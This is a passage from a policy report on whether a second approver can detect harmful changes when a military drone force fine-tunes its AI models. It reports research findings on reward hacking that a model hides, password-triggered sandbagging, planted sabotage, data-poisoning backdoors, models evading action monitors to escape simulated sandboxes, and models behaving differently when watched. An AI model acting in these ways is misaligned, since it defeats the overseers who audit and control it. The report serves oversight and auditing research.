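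Under these terms, a force could not retrain a model every week if its labels went straight to a weapon. A model that only draws boxes on an analyst's screen would seem to pass, since a person stands between it and the weapon. The manual makes a similar exception for aircraft mission planning software, which needs no certification because an operator enters the targets by hand and so provides the human intent. But an analyst who accepts nearly every box would still send the model's mistakes to the weapon, because this kind of isolation blocks data but doesn't stop misleading suggestions on a screen.

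### Leveson's argument against AI in nuclear command

Some safety engineers would keep AI out of the most dangerous systems altogether. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) argues that the world has so far avoided a nuclear catastrophe mainly because engineers designed nuclear systems conservatively, keeping them simple and mostly keeping software out of their critical functions. Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, concludes that nuclear command, control and communications should be developed using only the most rigorous methods, and that "unassurable technologies like AI are prohibited" as a result.

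The argument depends on how engineers come to trust a system before using it. They write down what it must do, keep the design simple enough to analyze, and check it against the requirements. Leveson rejects the idea that a team must build a safety-critical system before it can know what the system should do, but machine learning usually works roughly that way. The force cannot write a full description of a military truck, so it collects examples, trains a model and then finds out what the model has learned.

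Leveson also warns that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which the software registered as a landing, so it shut down the engines. The signal was normal, and the software followed its requirements. A laboratory that tested only a drone's vision model could miss this kind of problem. An NSCCA of modified software partly guards against it, because the checkers must also analyze every component that interfaces with the part that changed.

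The best reply to Leveson uses her own theory. If safety belongs to the whole system, engineers may not need to trust every part of it. They can put limits around a part they do not understand. The Air Force manual describes a small device that sits between the main processor and a critical function. It monitors a regular "keep alive" message and switches the function off if the messages stop. Checkers can verify the small device thoroughly, so the developer has less to prove about the complicated software behind it. Leveson recommends a similar approach to computer security, with systems designed so that an enemy who breaks in still cannot do any harm.

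A drone force could put a short, readable program between the vehicle model and any weapon. The program could go through a full NSCCA, and it would block any attack that was outside a set area or that no person had confirmed.

This works for limits that the program can check without interpreting the image. It cannot check whether the truck inside the permitted area is military, because identifying the truck was the model's job. Leveson attributes many accidents to a controller, human or machine, that has a false view of the situation, such as a pilot who mistakes a friendly aircraft for a hostile one. A vision model supplies that view, and the person who confirms the attack may be looking at a box the model drew. The reply therefore answers the fear that a model will fire a weapon by itself much better than the fear that it will mislead the people who do.

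Her conclusion also concerns nuclear command, where a single error could be catastrophic, so it does not rule out using an unproven model to sort surveillance video. It still suggests that passing an independent test is weaker evidence for a model than for missile code.

### What certification costs

The best public figures come from the Minuteman III, the Air Force's current land-based nuclear missile. In March 2021 Peraton, a defense contractor, won a contract worth up to $360.42 million for NSCCA and NSATE work on the missile through March 2039, according to the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Mar. 25, 2021* (2021). HigherGov's *FA820721D1001*, a listing of the contract, shows about $56 million committed by June 2026, or nearly $11 million a year, which is much less than the ceiling implies. HigherGov's *FA820721D1001-FA820724F1010* lists an estimated average staff of 34 for one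 order under the contract.

A team of 34 is a small commitment for checking a nuclear missile's software, but a force with 30 models that each needed a team that size would need about 1,000 checkers. Checking a vehicle detector should take fewer people than checking a missile, but they would have to be machine learning experts with security clearances who were willing to accept the cooling-off rule.

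The Air Force has also struggled to find more than one qualified checker. It awarded the Minuteman contract without competition because it believed only one company could do the work. Northrop Grumman won the previous contract in 2015 with the only offer, according to Federal Compass' *FA820415D0001*. The January 2021 notice in HigherGov's *NSCCA/NSATE* (2021) still named Northrop as the intended recipient. When the award went to Peraton two months later, the work stayed in El Segundo, California, and Layton, Utah, the same two places CBRNE Central had listed in 2015. Peraton (2021) claimed more than 45 years of work on the missile, so it seems likely that much of the old team carried on under a new name. Such a team knows the software extremely well, but the Air Force would have trouble replacing it if its judgment got worse.

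The search for an independent checker can continue years into a weapon's development, as it has for the Sentinel, the missile meant to replace the Minuteman. NSCCA is supposed to extend throughout development, which for Sentinel began in September 2020, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A notice in SamSearch's *Nuclear Surety Cross Check Analysis (NSCCA)* (2026) shows that the Air Force was still asking companies about options for independent checks of the missile's software in March 2026. Air Force Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026) reports that the software's design was also unfinished that February.

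Evidence on time is less precise, because the published dates cover whole weapon systems. The F-35A fighter's nuclear certification took more than ten years and involved 16 government and industry bodies, a program spokesman told Breaking Defense (2024). Janes (2024) reports that the certification was announced about two and a half years after nuclear flight trials ended. Much of that time went on aircraft, bombs and procedures, so the software check alone must have taken less. Still, a drone force that wants a retrained model within weeks could not wait nearly as long as the F-35A's certification took.

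The Air Force does not let programs cut regression tests to meet a release date. Its manual advises them to add people and equipment so that the tests finish sooner. A drone force could follow that advice with more computers and more test footage, but extra independent checkers may be hard to find even with a larger budget.

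## The case for one accountable authority without a second veto

A second approval also does harm when it delays a better model. Suppose the drone force's model mislabels 100 vehicles a day, and an engineer has trained a version that would halve that number. If approval takes ten days, the delay causes 500 extra mistakes. The commander answers for those mistakes, but the reviewer who delayed the fix usually does not.

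Officials who want a single accountable authority object to this mismatch. They think the person who answers for a result should have the power to decide, and that every added approver is one more person who can block a decision without bearing the cost. Even careful approvers cause delays. If each one wrongly holds up one good fix in 20, a single approver delays 5 percent of good fixes, and a chain of five delays

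1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226, or about 23 percent.

The objection to a second veto is stronger when the approver is a private company. Voters choose the president, who appoints the people who run the military, but nobody elected the company's executives.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted much of this view in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a January 9 memorandum. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define alignment, which in AI usually means how well a model's behavior matches what its makers intended.

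The strategy sets up seven "pace-setting projects," each under a single accountable leader. One project develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The memorandum also sets deadlines.

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 7 days | Anyone who denies a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office must justify the denial to an under secretary |
| 30 days after a model's public release | The military can use the latest commercial models |
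| 90 days | The Department has benchmarks for "model objectivity" to use in choosing suppliers |
| 180 days | AI contracts include standard "any lawful use" language |
| Six months | Users demonstrate the first results of each pace-setting project |

The "any lawful use" clause follows from Hegseth's instruction to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." He also ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful.

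Hegseth treated many existing approvals as "blockers," including security authorizations for software, testing and certification, contracting, hiring and limits on data sharing. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirements except those set by statute. The strategy does not mention two-person rules, but the board could presumably waive one that existed only in Department policy.

The under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, is responsible for setting up this board. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the Chief Digital and AI Office has also answered to that under secretary since August 2025. The office oversees the Department's rules on responsible AI, so the same official supervises both the people who look after the safeguards and the board that can waive them. GAO also described the Department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, which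 held that evidence of safety speeds adoption because people hesitate to use systems they do not trust.

The strategy's 30-day target is much harder to reconcile with independent certification than with joint approval. Two qualified people could review and sign a training job in a day or two, but an independent laboratory that needed three months to collect its own footage and test the model would miss the deadline.

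### The dispute with Anthropic

The argument about outside vetoes reached a crisis in 2026. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in fall 2025, Anthropic and the Department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform for its three million personnel. The Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

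Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company believed existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. Amodei told the Department that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, not from a wish to second-guess military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

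Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, or he would label it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." He formally designated it a supply-chain risk on March 3.

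Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms. It could not see what the Department asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Department had deployed it. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call the company in real time for authorization to make an exception to one of the two limits. This was the nearest thing to a veto during an operation. The court described it as an offer to permit exceptions. Michael took it to mean that officers might need a company's permission in the middle of a fight, and he wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain."

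Michael also argued in his memorandum that a hostile supplier could commit sabotage by hiding biases or backdoors in a model whose inner workings the Department could not inspect. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic would do this, and noted that the Department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On August 27 the court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, including that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. The judge added that the Department was free to choose its own suppliers.

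The Department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and challenges under that law go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court declined to suspend the designation. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25, the court ruled 2–1 for the Department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk.

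Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear it.

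Meanwhile the Department changed suppliers. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By September 10 the military had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude, and Michael expected to finish that month. The move began in early March, so most of it took about six months, although work on Maven, the Department's system for finding objects in imagery, moved earlier. A backup supplier is much more useful if its models are already connected to the Department's systems.

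### Several suppliers instead of a second approver

The Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model," which Michael told reporters at a roundtable was a mistake regardless of the dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The leading model changes from month to month, so a force tied to one supplier may be left with an inferior model. The January strategy also guards against this dependence by requiring program managers to build systems whose parts they can replace quickly.

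Reliance on a few models also creates a security risk. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional attack set in 2028, when a handful of AI agents write most American software. Chinese intelligence corrupts one agent and uses it to put flaws into the software of banks, defense contractors and government agencies. The developer finds out nine months later. If customers had spread their work across more suppliers, one corrupted model would have affected fewer customers.

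Getting a second opinion from a competing model is an attractive alternative for someone who dislikes second approvals, because the commander keeps full authority. But having several models helps a force notice a hidden fault only if it uses them to check one another, not just to replace one another. Michael described the new models as suited to different missions, which sounds more like using them as replacements.

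Suppose the drone force does use a second model as a check. Two suppliers' models examine the same images, and each wrongly marks 5 percent of civilian trucks as military. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong about the same truck

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the time, or once in 400 trucks.

The two models would disagree about 9.5 percent of civilian trucks, and an analyst could look at those. But some trucks, such as flatbeds with covered loads, may be hard for any model. If 2 percent of civilian trucks fool both models, the two agree on the wrong answer eight times as often as calculated.

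A common-cause failure occurs when one influence defeats two safeguards that seemed independent. Commercial models are prone to it because their developers use much of the same public data, so corrupted material on the internet could reach several of them. A military force can also cause the problem itself if it fine-tunes all its models on the same slanted set of images, because every model will learn the same slant. Using competing suppliers offers some protection against an insider at one company, but very little against an insider in the force who controls the shared data.

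Using several suppliers also means more testing. A new Claude model replaces the old one completely, since nobody can patch a model like ordinary software. If three suppliers each release a model every two months and the force adopts them all, it has to test 18 new models a year. An official who switches suppliers also makes a bigger change than an engineer who fine-tunes a model, because the switch replaces every weight at once. A force that relied on switching as its safeguard would therefore have good reason to require two people to approve it.

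### Lone action and policy authority

Hegseth complained that an outside company could restrict what the Department did, even if every officer in the Department agreed to it. A two-person rule for training stops one person from acting alone. Both approvers can belong to the same chain of command, so the rule does not give anyone the power he objected to.

Nuclear forces combine strict two-person rules with a single authority at the top. The president has sole authority to order a launch, while technicians may not work on a warhead alone. A technician's partner can stop an incorrect step but has no say in whether the country should keep the weapon.

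A drone force could divide authority in the same way. The commander decides that the model should catch more military trucks, even if that means more false alarms, and signs an order setting the penalty for a missed truck at 4. Two approvers check that the settings file contains a 4, that the images are the authorized ones and that the required tests were run. They can refuse if the file contains an 8, but not because they think the commander should have chosen a 2. If they refuse anyway, the commander can replace them, though that leaves a record.

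The force could also hold approvers accountable for delays. Hegseth's seven-day rule for data requests puts the burden on the person who refuses, and a similar rule could require an approver to give written reasons within a day. The commander would then know who was delaying a fix and why.

A two-person rule would not have given Anthropic what it wanted. Two officers can approve the use of a model in an autonomous weapon as easily as one can. Prohibiting such uses requires a law, a policy or a contract term, and a two-person rule only makes it harder for one person to violate that prohibition secretly.

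An approver can most easily tell lone action from policy when the commander's wishes fit into a written order. An order can specify a penalty of 4, but no commander will specify how many white pickups the training images should show, over which towns and at what time of day. An approver who asks whether the selection is fair is partly judging how much risk to civilians the force should accept, and a commander could reasonably see that as a second opinion on policy. But if the approver only checks that the files match the order, they may miss a slant in the images.

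## Can a second reviewer tell what a training run changed?

Suppose the second approver on the drone force's fine-tuning job wants to do more than match files to an order, and has both versions of the model, the new images, the settings and a week to look at them. A programmer with the same access to an ordinary program could usually predict what a change would do. If someone edits a flight program to raise the altitude limit from 400 to 4,000, a colleague who compares the two versions sees one changed line and knows what it means.

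### Weights, data and tests

Fine-tuning also leaves two versions to compare, but the comparison is nearly useless to a human reviewer. If a detector had only two weights, one for white paint and one for a canvas cover, and fine-tuning raised the weight for white paint from 0.1 to 0.6, a reviewer could object at once. A real detector might have 50 million weights, none of which stands for paint. Fine-tuning typically changes nearly all of them by small amounts, and anything the model has learned about white pickups is spread across them. A reviewer who read one difference per second would need 19 months to finish and would learn nothing about how the model identifies trucks.

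The images are easier to inspect, but a reviewer can't tell from looking at them what a model will learn. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which just 250 malicious documents planted a hidden behavior in language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Harmless-looking data can also pass on a trait. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) includes a test case in which a model developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. Screening helps, but a filter catches only what its designers thought to look for, so data that passes can still mislead.

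The remaining option is to test the finished model, but testing covers only the situations the testers try. Researchers have measured how well skilled people do this with more time and better tools than a second approver is likely to get.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to behave badly and another tries to find out how. In a well-known 2025 game, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, and not to reveal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered this hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit 52 flaws, and not every team found the objective even with tens of researcher-hours, as Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining*.

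Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent solved it in 13 percent of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. In one successful run, the agent saw signs in the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it. Searching the data and examining the internals were key to success, so an approver who receives only a finished model and a test report would lack the most useful evidence.

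The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a much worse result in a game about sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it is able to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team trained five language models. Two of them underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but could have harmless oddities meant to attract suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models.

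The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones as sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models itself, it classified two correctly, fewer than the three an approver would have got right by signing for all five without review.

One blue team and a handful of models are too few to give a reliable failure rate. The red team also built in the bad behavior deliberately, which may make it harder to find than an accidental fault, but that is the right case to test for a force worried about insiders.

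The game also produced a partial remedy. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test in question restored its full performance every time. The same training often improved honest models too, so it was a poor way to identify the sandbagging ones, but a force could use it as a precaution without knowing whether a model was sandbagging. This would be another training run, which someone would have to approve. It also requires the right to train the model, which AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that outside evaluators often lack.

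Auditors do much better when nobody has tried to hide anything. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human researcher then reviewed the results and correctly identified all five models within two hours.

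The agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its report. It had flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but averages over thousands of others hid their scores. The researcher found these conversations by opening those with the worst scores. A second approver who reads only a summary of the tests could easily make the agent's mistake.

### How much better tools help

The largest set of practice cases so far is AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues built from 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. These include quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The models had also learned not to admit to their hidden behaviors. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success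 if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries from a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal state toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that writes many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Two of these tools made the agent worse. When given the audit summaries, the agent focused on the problems described in them and asked the model fewer questions of its own. The honesty tool often produced false confessions from models, which the agent then pursued.

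Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. An approver examining a suspicious model wouldn't know which group it resembled. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have long since overtaken, so today's agents would probably score higher. But allowing ten guesses was generous, since an approver has to give a yes or no answer.

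Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so these figures don't measure false alarms, which could matter more in practice. Suppose one training job in 100 is bad, and a reviewer catches 58 percent of bad jobs but wrongly flags one good job in ten. In 1,000 jobs, the reviewer would catch about six of the ten bad ones and raise 99 false alarms, each delaying a fix that some unit was waiting for.

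### Comparing the model before and after

Unlike most of these auditors, a second approver usually has both the old model and the new one, and can compare them to look for what fine-tuning changed. Researchers call this model diffing.

Minder and colleagues fed random web text to a model before and after fine-tuning. They compared the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing an input, and averaged the difference over the first few words. They then translated that average difference into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary" and other cooking terms, even though the web text was not about baking.

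The researchers gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it to say what each of 33 models had learned. It identified the general subject for 91 percent of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 percent, even with ten times as many questions. The agent with the clues described the training accurately and specifically for only 30 percent of the models, and the agent without them did so for 1 percent.

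The result offers a working force limited reassurance because all 33 models had trained on a narrow subject, and the clues weakened when the training data became more varied. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues concluded that narrowly trained test models are unrealistically easy to interpret.

Kocher and colleagues instead compare the models' outputs, which requires no access to the internals. A language model gives every possible next word a score. Their method subtracts the old model's scores from the new model's across a large body of ordinary text and counts which words rise most often. It handled mixed data better than the activation method did. On a model with many planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of them, which would give an auditor a good start but miss the rest.

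Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (*Delta-Crosscoder*, 2026) trained a separate network to pick out internal patterns that differ between the two versions of a model. In ten test models, the network found the patterns responsible for the new behavior. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own training. The researchers train the add-on on many models whose planted behaviors they know, then apply it to new models.

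Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods on language models with hidden behaviors that only a secret trigger would set off. The strongest method used a program to partly decode the models' weights, which people cannot read, and it put a word naming the behavior among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But the researchers knew which word to look for, and a real reviewer would have to spot it in long lists of unrelated words. When they trained harmless versions on the same prompts, they found that two of their apparent detections reflected ordinary fine-tuning. Every method they tried failed against at least one attempt to evade it.

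Almost all of this work is on language models, whose changes a program can describe in words. A vehicle detector has only a few labels, so the drone force would have to compare its behavior on images. It could run the old and new models on the same 100,000 images and select those whose labels changed. If 2 percent changed, a person could review all 2,000 in under six hours, at ten seconds each. If the new model had started labeling white pickups outside market towns as military, those images would be among the 2,000.

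This is probably the most useful thing a second approver could do if they had a day to spare. It works only for scenes among the 100,000 images, and it would miss a fault the old model already had.

### When an AI agent does the training

AI agents now do a good deal of engineering work, and a force may well use one to prepare data and run training jobs. The second approver would then have to review the agent's conduct as well as the model it produced. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers commonly have another AI review an agent's conduct by reading a record of its actions and the reasoning it wrote down while working.

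This kind of review is getting harder, partly because models can work out more without writing it down, so a reviewer learns less from their written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that make agents possible to monitor and found that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before reached about six minutes.

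AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

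These agents were told to escape, so the study does not show how often one would misbehave unprompted. Still, an agent's action log is weaker evidence of what it did than it was a year ago. The study also found that models sometimes act differently when monitored. This weakens the evidence from tests of the finished model too, at least where that model is capable enough to notice the monitoring.

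### Repeating the run

A reviewer can avoid much of this difficulty by checking how the weights were produced instead of trying to interpret them. The reviewer takes the approved images, code, settings and base weights, runs the training again on separate computers, and compares the two sets of weights. If they match exactly, nobody added other images, changed a setting after approval or swapped the final weights file. The Air Force's nuclear checkers apply the same test when they compile a program themselves and compare it with the delivered file.

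Ordinary training fails this test even when everyone is honest, mostly because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the 4s first, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 makes 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

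A graphics chip splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and for some operations it adds their results in whatever order they finish. The order affects rounding, so repeating a training run can produce slightly different numbers. Each training step builds on the one before, and after thousands of steps the weights from the two runs can differ almost everywhere. Two models trained to recognize trucks, for example, will usually score about the same on a test but disagree about some individual trucks. A reviewer who repeats the run and accepts a near match could therefore miss a small deliberate change.

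To make training deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same weights, the force has to fix everything that can vary. It must record the starting values of the random number generators that shuffle and crop the images. It must also keep the same software versions and the same type and number of chips, and use only routines that add numbers in a fixed order. Common training libraries offer such routines, but they are usually slower. The force also has to keep a matching set of chips for as long as it wants to check old models.

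Repeating a training run is cheap for a small model. If the vehicle detector takes ten hours to fine-tune on eight rented chips at $3 an hour each, the repeat costs $240. At $100 an hour, the 240 person-hours that AISI's blue team spent on its five models would cost $24,000. A force that trains small detectors has little reason not to repeat every run in full.

Repeating a $100 million training run for a large language model would cost another $100 million, but a reviewer can rerun parts of it instead. The trainer saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals, along with a list of the data used between one snapshot and the next. A record that lets someone else verify which data trained the model is known as a proof of training data.

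A run of 10,000 steps with a snapshot every 100 steps has 100 segments. The trainer first hands over the hashes of all the snapshots, so that nobody can alter one later. The reviewer picks ten segments at random only after receiving the hashes. For each segment, the reviewer loads the starting snapshot, feeds in the listed data in the listed order and checks that the result matches the next snapshot. This costs a tenth of the original run, or $10 million in the example.

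Each snapshot takes about three times as much space as the weights alone, because restarting the usual training methods also requires two running averages for each weight. Storing 101 snapshots is still much easier than storing one for every step.

Spot checks are more likely to catch an insider who has altered more of the run. If an insider used unapproved data in ten of the 100 segments, checking ten at random would catch it about two times in three. If the insider altered only one segment, the chance falls to one in ten, and the reviewer would have to rerun 95 segments to be 95 percent sure of finding it. That is a serious weakness if a few hundred examples are enough to change a model. The checks still have some deterrent value because an insider can't know beforehand which segments the reviewer will pick.

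The reviewer can also test a snapshot against the data list without rerunning anything. Models tend to do better on examples they were trained on than on similar ones they weren't, so the reviewer would notice if the list were full of images that weren't used in training. It would be hard to show with the same test that nobody had added a few unlisted images to the training data.

Even a perfect match does not rule out problems, because the second run will reproduce a slanted choice of images or a bad setting that two people approved. A rerun also starts from the same base weights, so anything wrong with them will be in both copies. The force may have bought those weights from a company whose training it cannot repeat.

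### What a reviewer can sign for

The signed manifest already lets a second approver vouch for the inputs to a training job. A deterministic rerun would also let the approver vouch that those inputs produced these weights. Few organizations are set up for this, but for small models the obstacle is mostly the effort of arranging it. To describe the model's behavior, the approver can report how it did on a named set of images and which labels changed from the old model.

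Nobody can yet certify that a model has no hidden behavior. Auditors who knew that some models were bad, and had weeks of combined working time, still approved a bad one and rejected good ones. Auditing tools have improved since then, but mostly on language models with narrow, artificial faults.

The nuclear two-person rule requires a partner who can promptly detect an incorrect act. A second approver for a training run can meet that standard when someone swaps a file or alters a penalty. The approver can detect a slanted choice of images only by thinking to test the right scenes, and cannot yet meet the standard for a fault that someone has deliberately hidden.

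## Which changes should need two approvals?

A second approver needs most of a day to compare two versions of a model on 100,000 images. The drone force might make dozens of changes a week, from adding a few hundred images to replacing the model, and it could not spare a qualified person for that long on each one. But if the force exempts small changes, engineers have a reason to describe large changes as small.

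Suppose the force adds a language model, which reads the vehicle detector's labels, looks up the rules of engagement and recommends that an officer engage, watch or ignore each vehicle. The force now has two models to protect, and there are more ways to change what the officer sees.

### Nine kinds of edit

At least nine kinds of edit can change a model's disposition. One is an edit to the reward, the score that some kinds of training give a model's outputs to make high-scoring ones more common.

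| Edit | How it could change the recommendations | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A new model replaces the one the force fine-tuned, and any behavior may shift | Yes, all of them |
| Training data | The new images show white pickups mostly near enemy depots | Yes, after retraining |
| Labeling instructions | A new sentence tells labelers to mark covered flatbeds as military | Yes, after retraining |
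| Reward | Training rewards recommendations that officers accept, so the model learns to agree with them | Yes, after retraining |
| Data filters | A program that removes blurred images also removes most images taken at dusk | Yes, after retraining |
| Compression | Rounding the weights to fit a small computer makes the model worse at rare vehicles | Yes, slightly |
| Decision threshold | A lower minimum score puts more doubtful boxes on the screen | No |
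| Standing instructions | A new line in the system prompt tells the model to favor engaging when unsure | No |
| Reference documents | Someone replaces the rules of engagement that the model looks up | No |

A rule that covered only the weights would miss the last three. The Grok incident came from an edit to standing instructions, so a check on the weights would not have detected it. Reference documents may be the easiest to overlook, because updating them looks like routine office work.

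### Why the stated purpose is a poor guide

Experiments on language models suggest that it would be a mistake to require a second approval only when an engineer's stated purpose for a change sounds worrying.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

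The rate depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that it was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's team picked because the answers were interesting, but 6 percent on 48 questions that the team registered in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. They also trained 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, using two random seeds (the starting values for a run's random choices). Each model completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another AI scored the completions. Only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion weights, were clearly more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code under both seeds. Three more showed a clear effect under one seed but not the other, although the data and the purpose were the same.

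The length of training also mattered. In one run, the largest model had learned 93 percent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, but emergent misalignment appeared only later. An engineer who raised the number of steps from 8 to 40 could honestly describe the change as a small improvement in accuracy.

Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 training sets and measured how far each model moved from its starting point. For 12 of the sets, they also trained copies on the same prompts with good answers, and those copies hardly changed. With the bad answers, the average shift ranged from almost nothing in one model to more than half the maximum possible in another. The two newest models shifted least.

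Small features of the data can matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but the effect depended largely on the length of the responses. A reviewer who read a fair summary of that data would probably not have asked about length.

A change with a harmless aim can also have broad effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer and found that the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points (*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*). Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the cause (*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*). They found that models became less reliable even after training with a neutral tone, and they blame the mismatch between the training data and the test tasks. If they are right,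 a change's stated purpose is an even worse guide to whether it needs two approvals, because the damage has little to do with what the engineer was trying to achieve.

Schreiber and Goldstein describe a hypothetical defense ministry that trains a model to refuse fewer requests and ends up with one that deceives its users. Reducing refusals is a real aim, as the title of *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) shows.

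All of these experiments used language models, but fine-tuning a vehicle detector on desert images might similarly change how it labels trucks in a town.

### Drawing the line by component, behavior or consequence

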